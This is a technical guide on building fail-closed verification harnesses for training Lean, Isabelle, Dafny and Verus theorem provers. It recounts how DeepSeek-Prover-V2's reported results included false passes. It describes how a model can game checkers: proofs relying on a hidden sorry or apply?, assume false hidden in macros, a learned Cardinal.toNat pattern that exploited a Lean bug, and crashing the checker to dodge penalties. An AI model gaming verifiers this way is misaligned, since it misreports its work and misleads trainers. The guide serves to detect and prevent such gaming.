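A service that retries automatically and returns only the final result can hide useful information about failed attempts. While collecting their benchmark, Milikic and colleagues checked 81,660 candidates and recorded 507 exceptions, of which 418 were timeouts. The other 89 amount to about one per 1,024 candidates. If each training step checked 1,024 candidates and the model began to write proofs that strained the checker, that number might rise to ten per step. A trainer who could see every attempt would notice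 the change immediately, but one who saw only final replies might notice nothing except slower scoring. The service can avoid this problem and still retry automatically if it returns the history of attempts with the result.

### What to log for each attempt

The log needs one record per attempt rather than one per proof. Each record should contain the request identifier, which stays the same across retries, along with the attempt number, the worker and its machine, the ending, and the peak memory. For reused workers, it should also contain the memory that the worker held before the check began. An invented example shows why:

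| Request | Attempt | Worker | Memory at start | Peak memory | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5107 | 1 | 12 | 1.3 GB | 8.4 GB | Timeout after 120 s |
| 5163 | 1 | 12 | 8.3 GB | 8.5 GB | Killed, signal 9 |
| 5163 | 2 | 40 | 1.3 GB | 1.5 GB | Proved |

The full log shows that request 5163 added only 0.2 GB each time and that worker 12 still held about 7 GB from request 5107. If the log had only the two records for request 5163, without the memory at the start, it would look like the proof sometimes needs 8.5 GB.

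The program that supervises the worker should write these records, because a killed worker can't. It should write the first part before the check begins and the ending after the check stops. If the supervisor itself dies, the log still contains an attempt with no ending, which someone can find and count.

Linux can supply the memory figures if each worker has its own control group, the unit in which Linux limits and counts resources. If the whole pool shares one group, an increase in `oom_kill` shows only that some process in the pool ran out of memory. When a worker is reused, the kernel's peak figure can cover all its work since it started, so the supervisor should take regular samples during each check. Ren and Li sampled memory once a second in their experiments.

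Attempt numbers also matter when a machine loses its connection but keeps working. The router sends the request to another machine, and two answers may arrive for the same identifier. The harness should log both. If one is a pass and the other a rejection, at least one worker was probably damaged, and a fresh process should check the proof again.

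## Writing the rule that turns an outcome into pass or fail

False passes can occur even when the log records how every check ended, because the code that assigns the score is usually separate from the code that supervises the workers. A fail-open rule accepts a proof when the result is missing, and a fail-closed rule does not. Programmers usually write a fail-open rule by accident, when code that handles every reply they have tested also accepts a missing one.

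### How ordinary code accepts a missing result

The snippets in this section are simplified Python that illustrates common faults. The most basic fault is that of the parser described earlier, which treats a missing message list as an empty one:

```python
def passed(reply):
    errors = [m for m in reply.get("messages", [])
              if m["severity"] == "error"]
    return len(errors) == 0
```

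For an empty record that stands in for a lost reply, this function returns `True`. A default value can have the same effect in one line:

```python
valid = record.get("valid", True)
```

Someone might add this default because older records lack the field, but then a record that lacks it because the check did not finish also counts as valid. Li and Li had a related problem when they corrected a scoring fault in their results. Their script selected the rows to recheck by a field name that some record files did not use, so it skipped the rows in those files without raising an error.

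Exception handlers are another common source:

```python
def keep(proof):
    try:
        return passed(check(proof, timeout=60))
    except Exception:
        return True
```

This is reasonable in a script that removes broken proofs from a dataset, where a network fault should not delete good data. If someone later reuses `keep` as a reward function, every timeout earns the reward. A handler that only writes to the log can be just as harmful:

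```python
for proof in proofs:
    try:
        ok = passed(check(proof, timeout=60))
    except TimeoutError:
        log.warning("timeout")
    scores.append(ok)
```

After a timeout, `ok` still holds the result for the previous proof. A proof that times out right after a valid one therefore passes.

### Exit statuses and summary lines

A harness that runs the checker from the command line can read the exit status of the wrong program:

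```sh
timeout 60 lean Proof.lean | tee proof.log
echo $?
```

The second line prints the exit status of `tee`, which copies Lean's output to a file and succeeds even if Linux has killed Lean. In Bash, the setting `pipefail` makes a pipeline fail if any command in it fails. Similarly, HTTP status 200 only means that the server delivered a reply. Lean's own exit status is not enough either, because Lean only warns about a proof that contains `sorry` and still exits with status 0.

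Searching a summary for a reassuring phrase is also unreliable. Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, a benchmark of 782 Dafny programs, print the summary lines for several versions of a binary search. The correct version ends with "3 verified, 0 errors" and a faulty one with "2 verified, 2 errors". A harness that searches for "0 errors" scores both correctly, but it can go wrong in at least three ways:

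- The phrase can appear beside a timeout, as noted earlier.
- The text "10 errors" contains the text "0 errors", so a program with ten errors passes.
- A program that contains `assume false`, from which any conclusion follows, produces exactly the same summary as the correct version.

Reading the counts as numbers and requiring that nothing timed out fixes the first two problems. The third requires inspecting the program itself, so Loughridge and colleagues accept a program only if the model kept the original specification and used neither `assume false` nor `{:verify false}`, which switches off verification.

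Verus has the same weakness. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) had language models prove properties of distributed systems in Verus. They warn that Verus can report 0 errors for a proof that assumes its own conclusion. A search for forbidden words can miss this, because a model can hide `assume(false)` in a macro or use another name to import `admit`, which accepts a goal without proof. Their checks cover both tricks.

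A text search can also fail because of punctuation. Li and Li's first check for `sorry` missed Lean's warning when the word was in backticks. After they corrected it, 224 of 3,197 recorded passes, or 7%, became failures. Eleven of their search runs had stopped early because a false pass seemed to have solved the problem. Their study compares repairing a failed proof with a baseline of starting afresh. Only 7 of the 224 false passes came from prompts that showed the model its failed proof, so the error had inflated the baseline far more than the repair method.

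### Results that belong to another proof or came too early

A harness can also read a genuine success that belongs to a different proof. Suppose it sends five proofs, A to E, and the reply to C is lost:

```python
for proof, reply in zip(proofs, replies):
    score[proof] = passed(reply)
```

Python's `zip` pairs the lists by position and stops at the end of the shorter one. C receives D's reply, so C gets a false pass if D is valid. D receives E's reply, and E receives no score, which a later default may turn into a pass. A chart of the overall pass rate would not reveal the fault, because almost every reply still counts once and the rate hardly changes. When the batch contains several attempts at each problem, most of the misplaced rewards go to the wrong attempt at the right problem. Setting `strict=True` makes `zip` raise an error if the lengths differ, but matching replies by request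 identifier is safer because it also handles replies that arrive out of order.

A result file can outlive the check that wrote it:

```python
run_checker("Proof.lean", output="result.json")
return load("result.json")["valid"]
```

If the checker stops before it writes anything, the second line reads the previous proof's result. A harness can avoid this by naming each result file after a hash of the input, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the input does. The hash should cover everything that can change the result, including the statement, the proof, the library versions and the limits. Ren and Li's service stores the results of its whole-file checks by content this way. Strelbytska and colleagues' system applies the same principle to a code repository. It records each check against a specific commit and merges a proof only if the latest commit has itself passed.

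With Isabelle, a harness can read the right proof's messages before checking has finished:

```python
edit(theory, proof)
return no_errors(get_state(theory))
```

In the version of PIDE MCP that Ren and Li measured, a typical block of proof text took 0.37 seconds to settle, so reading its state immediately would usually show no errors even if the proof was faulty. Their test program checked the state every 0.1 seconds until the block settled.

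### A rule that requires positive evidence

Fixing these faults one at a time leaves the harness open to the next one. It is better to return "proved" only when a set of facts is present, and to treat everything else as something other than a proof:

```python
def verdict(req, res):
    if res is None or res.finished is not True:
        return "inconclusive"
    if (res.request_id, res.input_hash) != (req.id, req.input_hash):
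        return "inconclusive"
    if res.theorems is None:      # no inspection of the environment
        return "inconclusive"
    thm = res.theorems.get(req.theorem)
    if (thm is not None
            and thm.statement == req.statement
            and "sorryAx" not in thm.axioms
            and thm.axioms <= req.allowed_axioms):
        return "proved"
    if res.limit_reached is not False:
        return "inconclusive"
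    return "rejected"
```

`req` is the harness's own record of the request, and `res` is the response. The operator `<=` tests whether one set is a subset of another. The caller should treat any exception in this function as inconclusive. It should also refuse to send a request that has no identifier or hash, because two missing values would match each other.

The function decides whether a theorem is proved by looking it up and testing its axioms, not by searching for error messages. After a failed tactic, Lean usually still adds the theorem so that later code can refer to it, but fills the gap with `sorryAx`, and the axiom test then rejects the theorem. If Lean did not add the theorem, the lookup fails.

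A short reply such as `{"env": 1}` does not contain enough evidence for this rule. The harness can get some of the missing evidence by sending a second command, `#print axioms sq_eq_four`, to the environment identified in the first reply. Lean then prints the axioms or a line stating that there are none, and reports an error if the theorem does not exist. The harness needs that line because some valid proofs use no axioms, and treating a missing axiom list as an empty one would repeat the original fault.

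Each condition covers a different kind of failure:

| Condition | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The check finished | Kills, crashes, outer timeouts, partial logs, unsettled Isabelle theories | Failed tactics and Lean's own limits, which still produce a complete reply |
| The result belongs to this request | Shifted batches, late replies, stale files | Any fault in the proof |
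| The named theorem exists | Empty files, proofs of some other theorem, theorems that Lean never added | A changed statement |
| The statement is the requested one | Weakened or altered theorems | A reference statement that was wrong from the start |
| No dependence on `sorry` | Gaps, including gaps in lemmas that the proof uses | Other unproved assumptions |
| Only allowed axioms | Newly invented axioms | Declarations that bypassed the kernel |

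Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a proposal on Lean's discussion forum, explains why the existence test is needed. The tool lean4checker rechecks a file's finished declarations with the kernel but does not check that the expected theorem is among them, so it would not have caught the Lean bug that inflated DeepSeek-Prover-V2's reported results.

A candidate's file can change what a statement means without changing how it is displayed. Rute gives a two-line example that redefines addition on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The file compiles, lean4checker accepts it, and Lean displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A harness that compares displayed text would therefore accept the proof, as would one that adds its own copy of the statement to the end of the candidate's file, where the new meaning of `+` would still apply. The harness has to build the reference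 statement in a clean environment and compare the underlying terms, along with any definitions the statement uses. This can cause false rejections, because Lean may translate the same statement into slightly different terms in the two files. Rute considers a few false rejections acceptable, but not false passes.

Most harnesses can allow Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. But Rute points out that the benchmark CombiBench uses axioms in some problem statements, and a fixed list of three would reject every proof of those problems, so each problem should have its own list of allowed axioms. Li and Li searched the text of 7,217 accepted proofs for axiom declarations and similar constructs and found none. They acknowledge that this is not the same as listing the axioms each theorem depends on.

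The last gap in the table concerns who reports the evidence. Lean files can run programs while Lean checks them, and Niels Voss notes in Rute's thread that such a program can change what `#print axioms` does. A full replay gives stronger protection but takes longer. Xin and colleagues compared AXLE's strict check with two replay tools, SafeVerify and comparator, on 1,000 requests from their service. AXLE's median time was below one second, about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than comparator. Chris Bailey argues in Rute's thread that a full replay is unsuitable for a training loop. A practical compromise is to run a fast strict check on every attempt and a replay on any proof that someone intends to publish or rely on.

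### "Nothing failed" and "the theorem is proved"

Ren and Li build part of this distinction into the replies of Isabelle Pool Server. A submission succeeds if none of its commands produced an error. The theorem counts as proved only if the submission succeeded, left no proof open and did not use `sorry`. Four fields carry this information:

- `success` is true if no command failed.
- `proof_open` is true if the submission left a proof unfinished.
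- `used_sorry` is true if it contained a placeholder.
- `timed_out` is true if the time budget ran out.

Suppose a model submits only the line `lemma "x + 0 = x"`. Isabelle accepts it and waits for a proof. No command has failed, so `success` is true, but `proof_open` is also true and the lemma remains unproved. If the model adds `sorry`, `proof_open` becomes false and `used_sorry` becomes true. Only a real proof, such as `by simp`, gives the right combination. The example client computes it in one line:

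```python
proved = r["success"] and not r["proof_open"] and not r["used_sorry"]
```

The square brackets make a missing field raise an exception, whereas `r.get("proof_open")` would return `None`, which `not` turns into `True`. A stricter version would require `r["proof_open"] is False`. The formula does not need `timed_out`, because a timeout already makes `success` false. The client can use `timed_out` to distinguish a proof that ran out of time from one that Isabelle rejected.

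The service looks for `sorry` as a command that Isabelle has parsed, so the word has no effect in a comment. Li and Li found a Lean proof that a plain text search would have rejected. It contained `sorry` inside a `try` block that failed, and the finished proof raised no `sorry` warning.

These fields do not establish that the proved statement is the requested one or detect new axioms. By default, a separate filter rejects any text that contains Isabelle's `axiomatization` command or commands that run ML code or access files. An operator can switch the filter off, which would leave the pass rule unchanged but make it much weaker. Ren and Li plan a strict check that compares the statement with a reference and rejects any theorem that relies on an oracle (Isabelle's term for a result accepted without a full proof), such as `sorry`. Until that check exists, they recommend a fresh build of the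 whole file when a result has to be final.

*Kimina Lean Server*, by contrast, leaves the client to derive the status from Lean's messages. It doesn't need a counterpart to `proof_open`, since Lean reports an unfinished proof as an error, but the client has to find `sorry` among the warnings. The harness that Li and Li built on this server accepts a proof if there are no errors and no `sorry` warning. An empty reply would meet both conditions, so their records need the separate infrastructure status that they also keep. The harness builds each file from its own copy of the statement, so the model cannot submit an easier theorem.

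### Recording three outcomes

A harness should record at least three outcomes (proved, rejected and inconclusive), even if the reward has only two values. Binary rewards alone don't show which checks were inconclusive. If the trainers later change how they treat timeouts, they can use the recorded outcomes to recompute the old scores without running the checks again.

Strelbytska and colleagues show why the extra label is useful. Their prover found proofs for 492 of 500 problems. Of the other eight, four exhausted their budget and four failed because of an error at the company that served the model. When they reran those four with the same settings, the prover solved each one in a single iteration. If they had recorded only "solved" and "not solved", they would have had no reason to rerun them. The error was in the model's service, not the verifier, but a lost proof check creates the same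 problem.

A benchmark with a published time limit can count a timeout as a failure and still record the cause. When the same team tested eleven models, an attempt that used up its ten verification tries got its own label, `verif_cap`, and counted as a failure. Without such labels, readers could mistake a slower server for a weaker model. If inconclusive checks rose from 3% to 10% of all attempts, the pass rate could fall even though the model's proofs were as good as before.

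The third outcome introduces a small trap of its own. In Python, any non-empty string counts as true, so the following code rewards every attempt, including the rejected ones:

```python
if verdict(req, res):
    reward = 1
```

The pass condition should be `verdict(req, res) == "proved"`. More detailed endings, such as a heartbeat limit or a memory kill, belong in a separate field so that a new kind of ending can't accidentally affect the score.

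### Six endings under two rules

Suppose a model makes six attempts at `sq_eq_four`, the theorem about 2 and −2, and each check ends differently. The fail-open harness uses the function `passed` from the start of this section, and its client library replaces every missing reply with an empty record. The fail-closed harness uses `verdict` and gets its evidence from a strict checker.

| Ending | What comes back | Fail-open rule | Fail-closed rule |
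|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | Environment number, no messages | Pass | Proved |
| Tactic error | A message marked "error" | Fail | Rejected |
| Heartbeat limit | A message marked "error" that names the limit | Fail | Inconclusive |
| Memory kill | No reply, signal 9 | Pass | Inconclusive |
| Lost reply | A connection error | Pass | Inconclusive |
| `sorry` | Environment number and a warning | Pass | Rejected |

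The fail-open rule passes four attempts, and three of those passes are false. It also treats the third and fourth attempts inconsistently, though both ran out of resources. The third fails and the fourth passes only because Lean enforced the limit on the third and Linux enforced the limit on the fourth.

If these six attempts form one group in training, the fail-open rule gives each of the four passes a group-relative advantage of about +0.71 and each of the two failures about −1.41. Training then reinforces the memory kill as much as the valid proof. If the fail-closed harness rewards "proved" with 1 and everything else with 0, the valid proof gets an advantage of about +2.24 and the other five attempts get about −0.45 each.

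The fail-closed rule still produces a false rejection if the fifth proof was valid and only its reply was lost, because that proof gets a reward of 0. The "inconclusive" label lets the harness find that attempt and check it again before assigning a reward.

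## Recorded cases of missing results read as proofs

In a well-documented case, the leading developer DeepSeek used a harness that counted a proof as successful if Lean reported no error. Within a day of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's release at the end of April 2025, readers of the paper noticed that two of its printed proofs proved nothing. Lean had processed both to the end without reporting an error. Because neither check timed out or crashed, the case doesn't show how the harness scored timeouts.

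### Two proofs in an appendix

In the first version of their paper, Ren and colleagues reported that their large model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates. A small model with 7 billion parameters solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, bringing the total to 62. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected and attributed it to the small model's frequent use of functions such as `Cardinal.toNat`, which turns a cardinal number (the size of a set, possibly infinite) into a natural number. The large model's proofs never used this technique. They presented it as a skill discovered by reinforcement learning and printed two of the proofs.

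One of these concerns an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. The theorem states that if some $a \times b$ submatrix contains only ones, then $ab \le n$. The printed proof is a chain of three steps:

$$ab = \mathrm{toNat}(ab) \le \mathrm{toNat}(n) = n$$

The two equalities only convert between number types. The middle inequality restates the whole theorem, and the model's only argument for it is the tactic `apply?`. The condition that the rows are orthogonal appears nowhere in the proof, although the theorem is false without it (a matrix of all ones has $ab = n^2$).

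The results also showed a weak setting unexpectedly leading on one benchmark, which is a reason to read its proofs. When it wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, the small model solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved only 11 with reasoning, and the large model solved 16 without it. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems, the small model without reasoning scored 24.7%, below both the small model with reasoning (29.6%) and the large model without it (31.2%).

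### How Lean lost the error

The tactic `apply?` searches the library and suggests theorems that might apply to the current goal. If one of them finishes the goal, the proof is genuine. Otherwise `apply?` closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`, so that a person still reading the suggestions doesn't get an extra message about an unfinished proof. Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`. Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, also gave this warning when `apply?` was the only fault.

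The warning vanished when the proof contained a second fault. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the cause. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and a proof must not introduce a level that the theorem's statement lacks. `Cardinal.toNat` can introduce one by accident. In Lean 4.9.0 the two faults interacted as follows:

1. `apply?` fills the goal with a "synthetic" `sorry`, the kind that Lean inserts after an error. Any code that does this is supposed to report an error first, but `apply?` did not.
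2. Lean detects the stray universe level and prepares an error message that contains part of the proof.
3. Lean suppresses the message because it contains a synthetic `sorry`, which normally means that the user has already seen an error.
4. The suppressed error still stops the elaborator before it adds the theorem to the environment. The warning about `sorry` would have come from that later step, so it never appears either.

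Kim Morrison reduced the fault to a few lines that don't even need Mathlib:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := f
```

Lean 4.9.0 reports no error for `f`, which appears to prove `False`, a statement from which everything follows. It rejects the last line with "unknown identifier 'f'" because it never added `f` to the environment. The kernel never accepted a bad proof, so Morrison classed the fault as a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. Combining `apply?` with a stray universe level triggered the bug. That probably explains why the model didn't use `apply?` everywhere, which puzzled people at first.

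Lean 4.13.0 fixed the bug. It checks universe levels later and continues after the error, so it adds the theorem and gives the warning about `sorry`.

Morrison argued that any AI pipeline should itself verify that the theorem it claims to have proved is in the environment. Jason Rute replied that Lean needs to provide a robust and easy tool for this, because otherwise people won't bother. Both points seem right, because the missing check is one line long and several experienced people had also left it out.

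### How outsiders found it

The first public doubt appeared on May 1, 2025, in a thread about the model in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive. Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small model, pointed out that both printed proofs used `apply?` and otherwise established nothing of substance. Rute noticed that the matrix proof ignored most of its assumptions and asked whether DeepSeek had a faulty harness.

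Less than three hours after Wang's message, Marco Dos Santos ran that proof through Kimina Lean Server. The server found no error but marked the proof as valid only if `sorry` is allowed. Dos Santos didn't give the Lean version, but it probably included the fix, because the server relies on Lean's messages and can't detect a warning that Lean never issues. Auguste Poiroux later found that another of the false proofs produced the warning in Lean 4.18.0 but not in 4.9.0.

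Poiroux had earlier used LeanInteract and Lean 4.9.0 to check all of DeepSeek's released solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and reported no issues. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed to a proof among them that relied on `apply?`. LeanInteract, a second harness, had repeated the false pass because it read the same messages from the same version of Lean.

For a day, participants blamed the REPL, an unrelated bug in `#print axioms`, and a limit on messages in the code editor. The software news site InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, who suspected that the REPL had failed to report a hidden `sorry`. Zhu then reproduced the fault without the REPL, using Lean's ordinary build command.

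Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, wrote in the thread that the previous DeepSeek prover's check relied on warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, compared this with other checks. Together with the tests in the two threads, his list gives the following results for the false proofs in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
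| Search the messages for errors and `sorry` | Pass |
| `lake build`, Lean's build command | Pass, exit status 0 |
| lean4checker | Pass, because the theorem is not there to recheck |
| `#print axioms` | Fail, unknown constant |
| Rob Lewis's autograder for student work | Fail, declaration not found |
| SafeVerify | Fail, theorem not found |

The three checks that work all look the theorem up by name.

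### Which results changed

DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F solutions, and only one contained `apply?`. That solution was supposed to prove that nonnegative numbers with product 1 have a sum at least as large as their count. The user GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 and ran it on the solutions, and SafeVerify rejected this proof. The problem is in the validation half of miniF2F, so discounting the proof lowers the score there from 222 to 221 out of 244 and doesn't change the headline score of 88.9% on the test half.

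These rechecks also ran into resource limits. One valid proof did not finish compiling in the SafeVerify run, and another participant measured its memory use at 17.8 GB. The proof passed on a machine with more memory. In David Xu's rebuild, a different proof stopped at 200,000 heartbeats because he had removed `set_option maxHeartbeats 0` from DeepSeek's files. Both cases appeared as failures, and the people running the checks looked for the cause before judging the proofs.

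Upgrading Lean removes the bug but can break existing proofs. When a participant called RexWang rechecked the solutions in Lean 4.19.0, it rejected 73 of them, about one in six, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. A few proofs overflowed the stack, and raising the recursion limit fixed seven.

The PutnamBench solutions were harder to assess because DeepSeek had sent them to the benchmark's maintainer but not published them. Outsiders had only the two printed proofs, and Zhu couldn't reproduce the second from the printed text, which had an indentation fault. He suspected that all the small model's proofs with `Cardinal.toNat` had the same flaw. Rute expected the large model's score to stay close to 49, since both false proofs came from the small one. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) later reported a score of 47 for the large model. The two printed proofs can't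 explain the drop, because they were not among the 49.

According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), DeepSeek's technical report now attributes the small model's pattern to the Lean bug. The pattern was a way to get a false pass, though the report's first version described it as a skill.

The role of reinforcement learning is less clear. The small model went through it, but Ren and colleagues also trained the model's non-reasoning mode on proofs that Lean had apparently verified in earlier rounds, so the model could have learned to imitate a false pass. Xin had seen no `apply?` in the previous prover's proofs, which suggests that the habit arose during the new training but doesn't show whether it came from reinforcement learning or from imitation.

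### An audit of the same model in a newer Lean

Vamshi and Yang tested the small DeepSeek model again with Lean 4.15.0 and Kimina Lean Server 2.0.0. They compared ordinary sampling of whole proofs with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of proof plans and spends more attempts on branches that have scored well. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had passed, for three provers and four benchmarks. Every pass that depended on `sorryAx` came from the DeepSeek model on PutnamBench, which had 659 problems by then:

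| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

The false passes would have changed the paper's conclusions. With tree search, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B solved 26 problems at the smaller budget and 36 at the larger. The DeepSeek model appeared to beat it at both budgets until the audit showed that it had solved clearly fewer problems at each. For whole proofs, quadrupling the attempts appeared to solve five more problems when it had solved only one more.

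Tree search produced more false passes than sampling, but Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the difference to the search, and each count comes from a single run. The search could plausibly contribute through its scoring. A branch's score includes the share of its attempts that pass the server's check, so a false pass directs further attempts to the same plan. The model's weights stayed fixed, so this effect doesn't require training.

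The evidence points to a fault in the first check in the harness, although Vamshi and Yang conclude that the Lean 4.9.0 bug persists in 4.15.0. When Morrison ran the reduced example in 4.15.0, Lean added the theorem and warned about `sorry`. In the example that Vamshi and Yang print, `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, so the theorem was in the environment, whereas under the old bug it would have been missing. The example also contains no `Cardinal` function. Lean had therefore recorded the gap, but the check failed to detect it. Vamshi and Yang describe the check as a scan for `sorry`. If it searched the candidate's text, it would miss `apply?`, which inserts a `sorry` without using the word.

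They call their audit "kernel-level", but `#print axioms` only reads Lean's records. It was enough to find these false passes.

### Other gaps in Lean's reports

The discussion of DeepSeek's proofs brought up three more faults. In each, the checker ran to the end, but its report left something out.

The first was in the standard REPL's tactic mode, which runs a proof one tactic at a time. Poiroux wrote in the thread on the model that this mode had until recently accepted some incomplete proofs. The REPL now checks the finished proof for gaps and returns an explicit status, and Poiroux proposed a similar check for whole files. DeepSeek probably didn't use tactic mode.

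The second case concerns `#print axioms` itself. Xu tested a false theorem that combined `sorry` with a stray universe level. Lean 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`, but a release candidate of 4.19.0 reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. The theorem had reached one of Lean's internal lists but not the kernel's. The command skips anything missing from the kernel's list, so its output was the same as for a theorem proved without axioms. Lean did print an error in this case, so Zhu recommended requiring both an error-free build and an acceptable list of axioms.

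Zhu also found a variant of the original bug that remained after the fix in 4.13.0. It puts `apply?` in the stated type of a `partial` definition, a kind of definition that Lean accepts without a proof that it terminates. In early May 2025, the current stable version of Lean gave no error or warning for it. Zhu reported the bug, and the developers fixed it for version 4.20.0-rc3.

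## What reward to give a check that did not finish

A harness should record a timed-out or crashed check as inconclusive, but the training algorithm still needs a reward for that attempt or an instruction to skip it. The four reasonable choices are to give a reward of zero, leave the attempt out of the update, recheck the proof with a larger budget, or have a trained model predict the result.

None of these choices should change the recorded verdict. In *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models propose loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a program's loop. A verifier separately checks whether the invariant holds and whether the program meets its specification, assuming the invariant holds. If the first check times out, the result is inconclusive even when the second succeeds, because the proof would rest on an unchecked assumption. If the second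 check refutes the specification, the program is wrong regardless of the first check's result.

### What a longer check found

The best evidence on how many timed-out proofs are valid comes from Milikic and colleagues. Of the attempts they logged during training, 24,359 contained Lean code, and 870 of these (3.6%) reached the 60-second limit. They later rechecked all 870 with a 600-second limit and found that 463 were valid and 334 were invalid. The other 73 still did not finish.

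The settled timeouts were therefore valid 58% of the time, compared with 64% for the attempts that Lean had finished within 60 seconds. In this run, reaching the limit was weak evidence that a proof was wrong.

Depending on the 73 unsettled cases, scoring every timeout as a failure would have rejected between 463 and 536 valid proofs, while scoring every timeout as a pass would have rewarded between 334 and 407 invalid ones. By the strict definition, all 870 would be false passes. Passing every timeout looks slightly better by a simple count of mistakes.

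In training, though, rewarding an invalid proof usually does more harm than failing to reward a valid one. A false pass gets its largest advantage when no attempt in the group is valid, and the model then learns to imitate only that invalid proof. If the harness rejects the only valid proof in a group, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A false rejection can push the model away from a valid proof when the group also contains successes, but the model still learns from those successes.

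The 58% figure also depends on how the model was trained. Milikic and colleagues did not reward timeouts, and their settings include a penalty of 0.02 for them, so training did not encourage them. If timeouts earned the full reward, an attempt that loops forever would score as well as a proof on every problem. Timeouts would probably become more common, and a smaller share would be valid. A reward of zero gives no credit for some valid proofs, but the model can then gain only by proving the theorem in less time.

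### One timeout in a mixed group

Suppose eight attempts at one problem produce three valid proofs, four failures and one timeout. The treatment of the timeout changes the group-relative advantage of every attempt:

| Treatment of the timeout | Each valid proof | Each failure | The timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of 0 in the group statistics, but no update | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
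| Leave it out entirely | +1.15 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Score it as a pass | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

A perfect checker would give the timed-out attempt +1.00 if it was valid and −0.77 if it was not. At the 58% validity rate, that reward averages about +0.26. Leaving the attempt out comes closest to this average among the simple treatments, as long as the model has no incentive to time out.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, uses the hybrid treatment in the second row for attempts that run out of tokens or turns. These attempts count toward the group's mean and standard deviation, but the model's weights are not updated on them. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), on agents that carry out long tasks, instead removes faulty attempts before computing the mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, an attempt that failed only because of the server would distort the scores of the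 other attempts in its group. For example, if the attempt that timed out in the table was actually valid, the treatment in the second row gives each failure −0.77 instead of the correct −1.00.

### Scoring the timeout as a failure

A reward of zero is the simplest choice, and it suits cases where the proof itself reaches the limit. Ma and colleagues report a timeout to their model as a failure to verify, not as an error in the environment. The rule is fairly mild in their setup, because the model has 20 turns per problem and keeps its best submission. A timeout uses up one turn, and the model can then try a simpler program.

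In most proof training the model gets no second turn, so a valid proof that times out loses its reward. This loss was small in Milikic and colleagues' log, where 463 valid proofs timed out, about 3% of all the valid proofs.

The reward for a timeout matters only relative to the reward for an ordinary failure, and small differences can have large effects. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, reward individual tactics as well as whole proofs. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each tactic from the error onward gets −0.1. A proof that exceeds their 15-second limit gets 0, both as a whole and for its tactics. On a problem the model cannot solve, a timeout therefore scores slightly better than a failure that Lean detects in time.

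The penalty of Milikic and colleagues works in the other direction. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight times out and gets a reward of −0.02, while the other seven fail and get 0. The mean is −0.0025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0066. Dividing by this standard deviation gives the timeout an advantage of −2.65 and each ordinary failure +0.38. The timeout's advantage is as large in magnitude as that of a single success with a reward of 1 among seven failures. If the timed-out proof was valid, training would strongly discourage the only valid proof in the group.

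The safest rule is to give a timeout the same reward as a rejected proof. Anyone who wants a small extra penalty for timeouts should turn off the division by the standard deviation or apply the penalty after it.

### Leaving out failures of the infrastructure

A reward of zero is harder to justify when the check failed for reasons unrelated to the proof. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a model that writes industrial code, including chip designs. One stage of training was penalizing the model for infrastructure failures, so the developers began retrying the affected checks. If they still could not judge an attempt, they marked it with −1, a value outside the normal range of rewards, and excluded it from both the group statistics and the update.

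The removal is essential because if the training code treated that −1 as an ordinary reward in the mixed group above, the lost attempt would get an advantage of −1.89, more than twice the penalty for a real failure. The same project had also made the opposite mistake. Its harness counted a chip design as working when the test program exited without an explicit pass or a failure message.

Infrastructure failures can be common. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a sample of a coding agent's early training attempts. About 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's code runs. At peak times the machines' disks were about 95% full and the system was almost constantly clearing space. Timeouts spoiled 6% to 7% of attempts, but this fell below 1% after the developers reduced disk use to about 60%. A reward of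 zero for those timeouts would mostly have penalized the model for full disks.

Leaving attempts out protects the model from the consequences of failures it caused. In the mixed group, an ordinary failure gets −0.87 and an omitted attempt gets 0, so a model that can crash the checker can avoid the penalty for a bad proof. Omission also shrinks the group, and if the remaining attempts all have the same outcome, they provide no training signal.

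### Deciding whether the proof or the infrastructure was at fault

Whether a check hits Lean's heartbeat limit depends almost entirely on the proof, and a reclaimed machine has nothing to do with the proof. Wall-clock timeouts, memory kills and worker crashes are harder to classify because either the proof or the infrastructure can cause them. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes this difficulty for an agent that runs arbitrary code and can therefore cause every kind of failure that the infrastructure can. A Lean file can also run programs during checking, so a theorem prover has some of the same ability.

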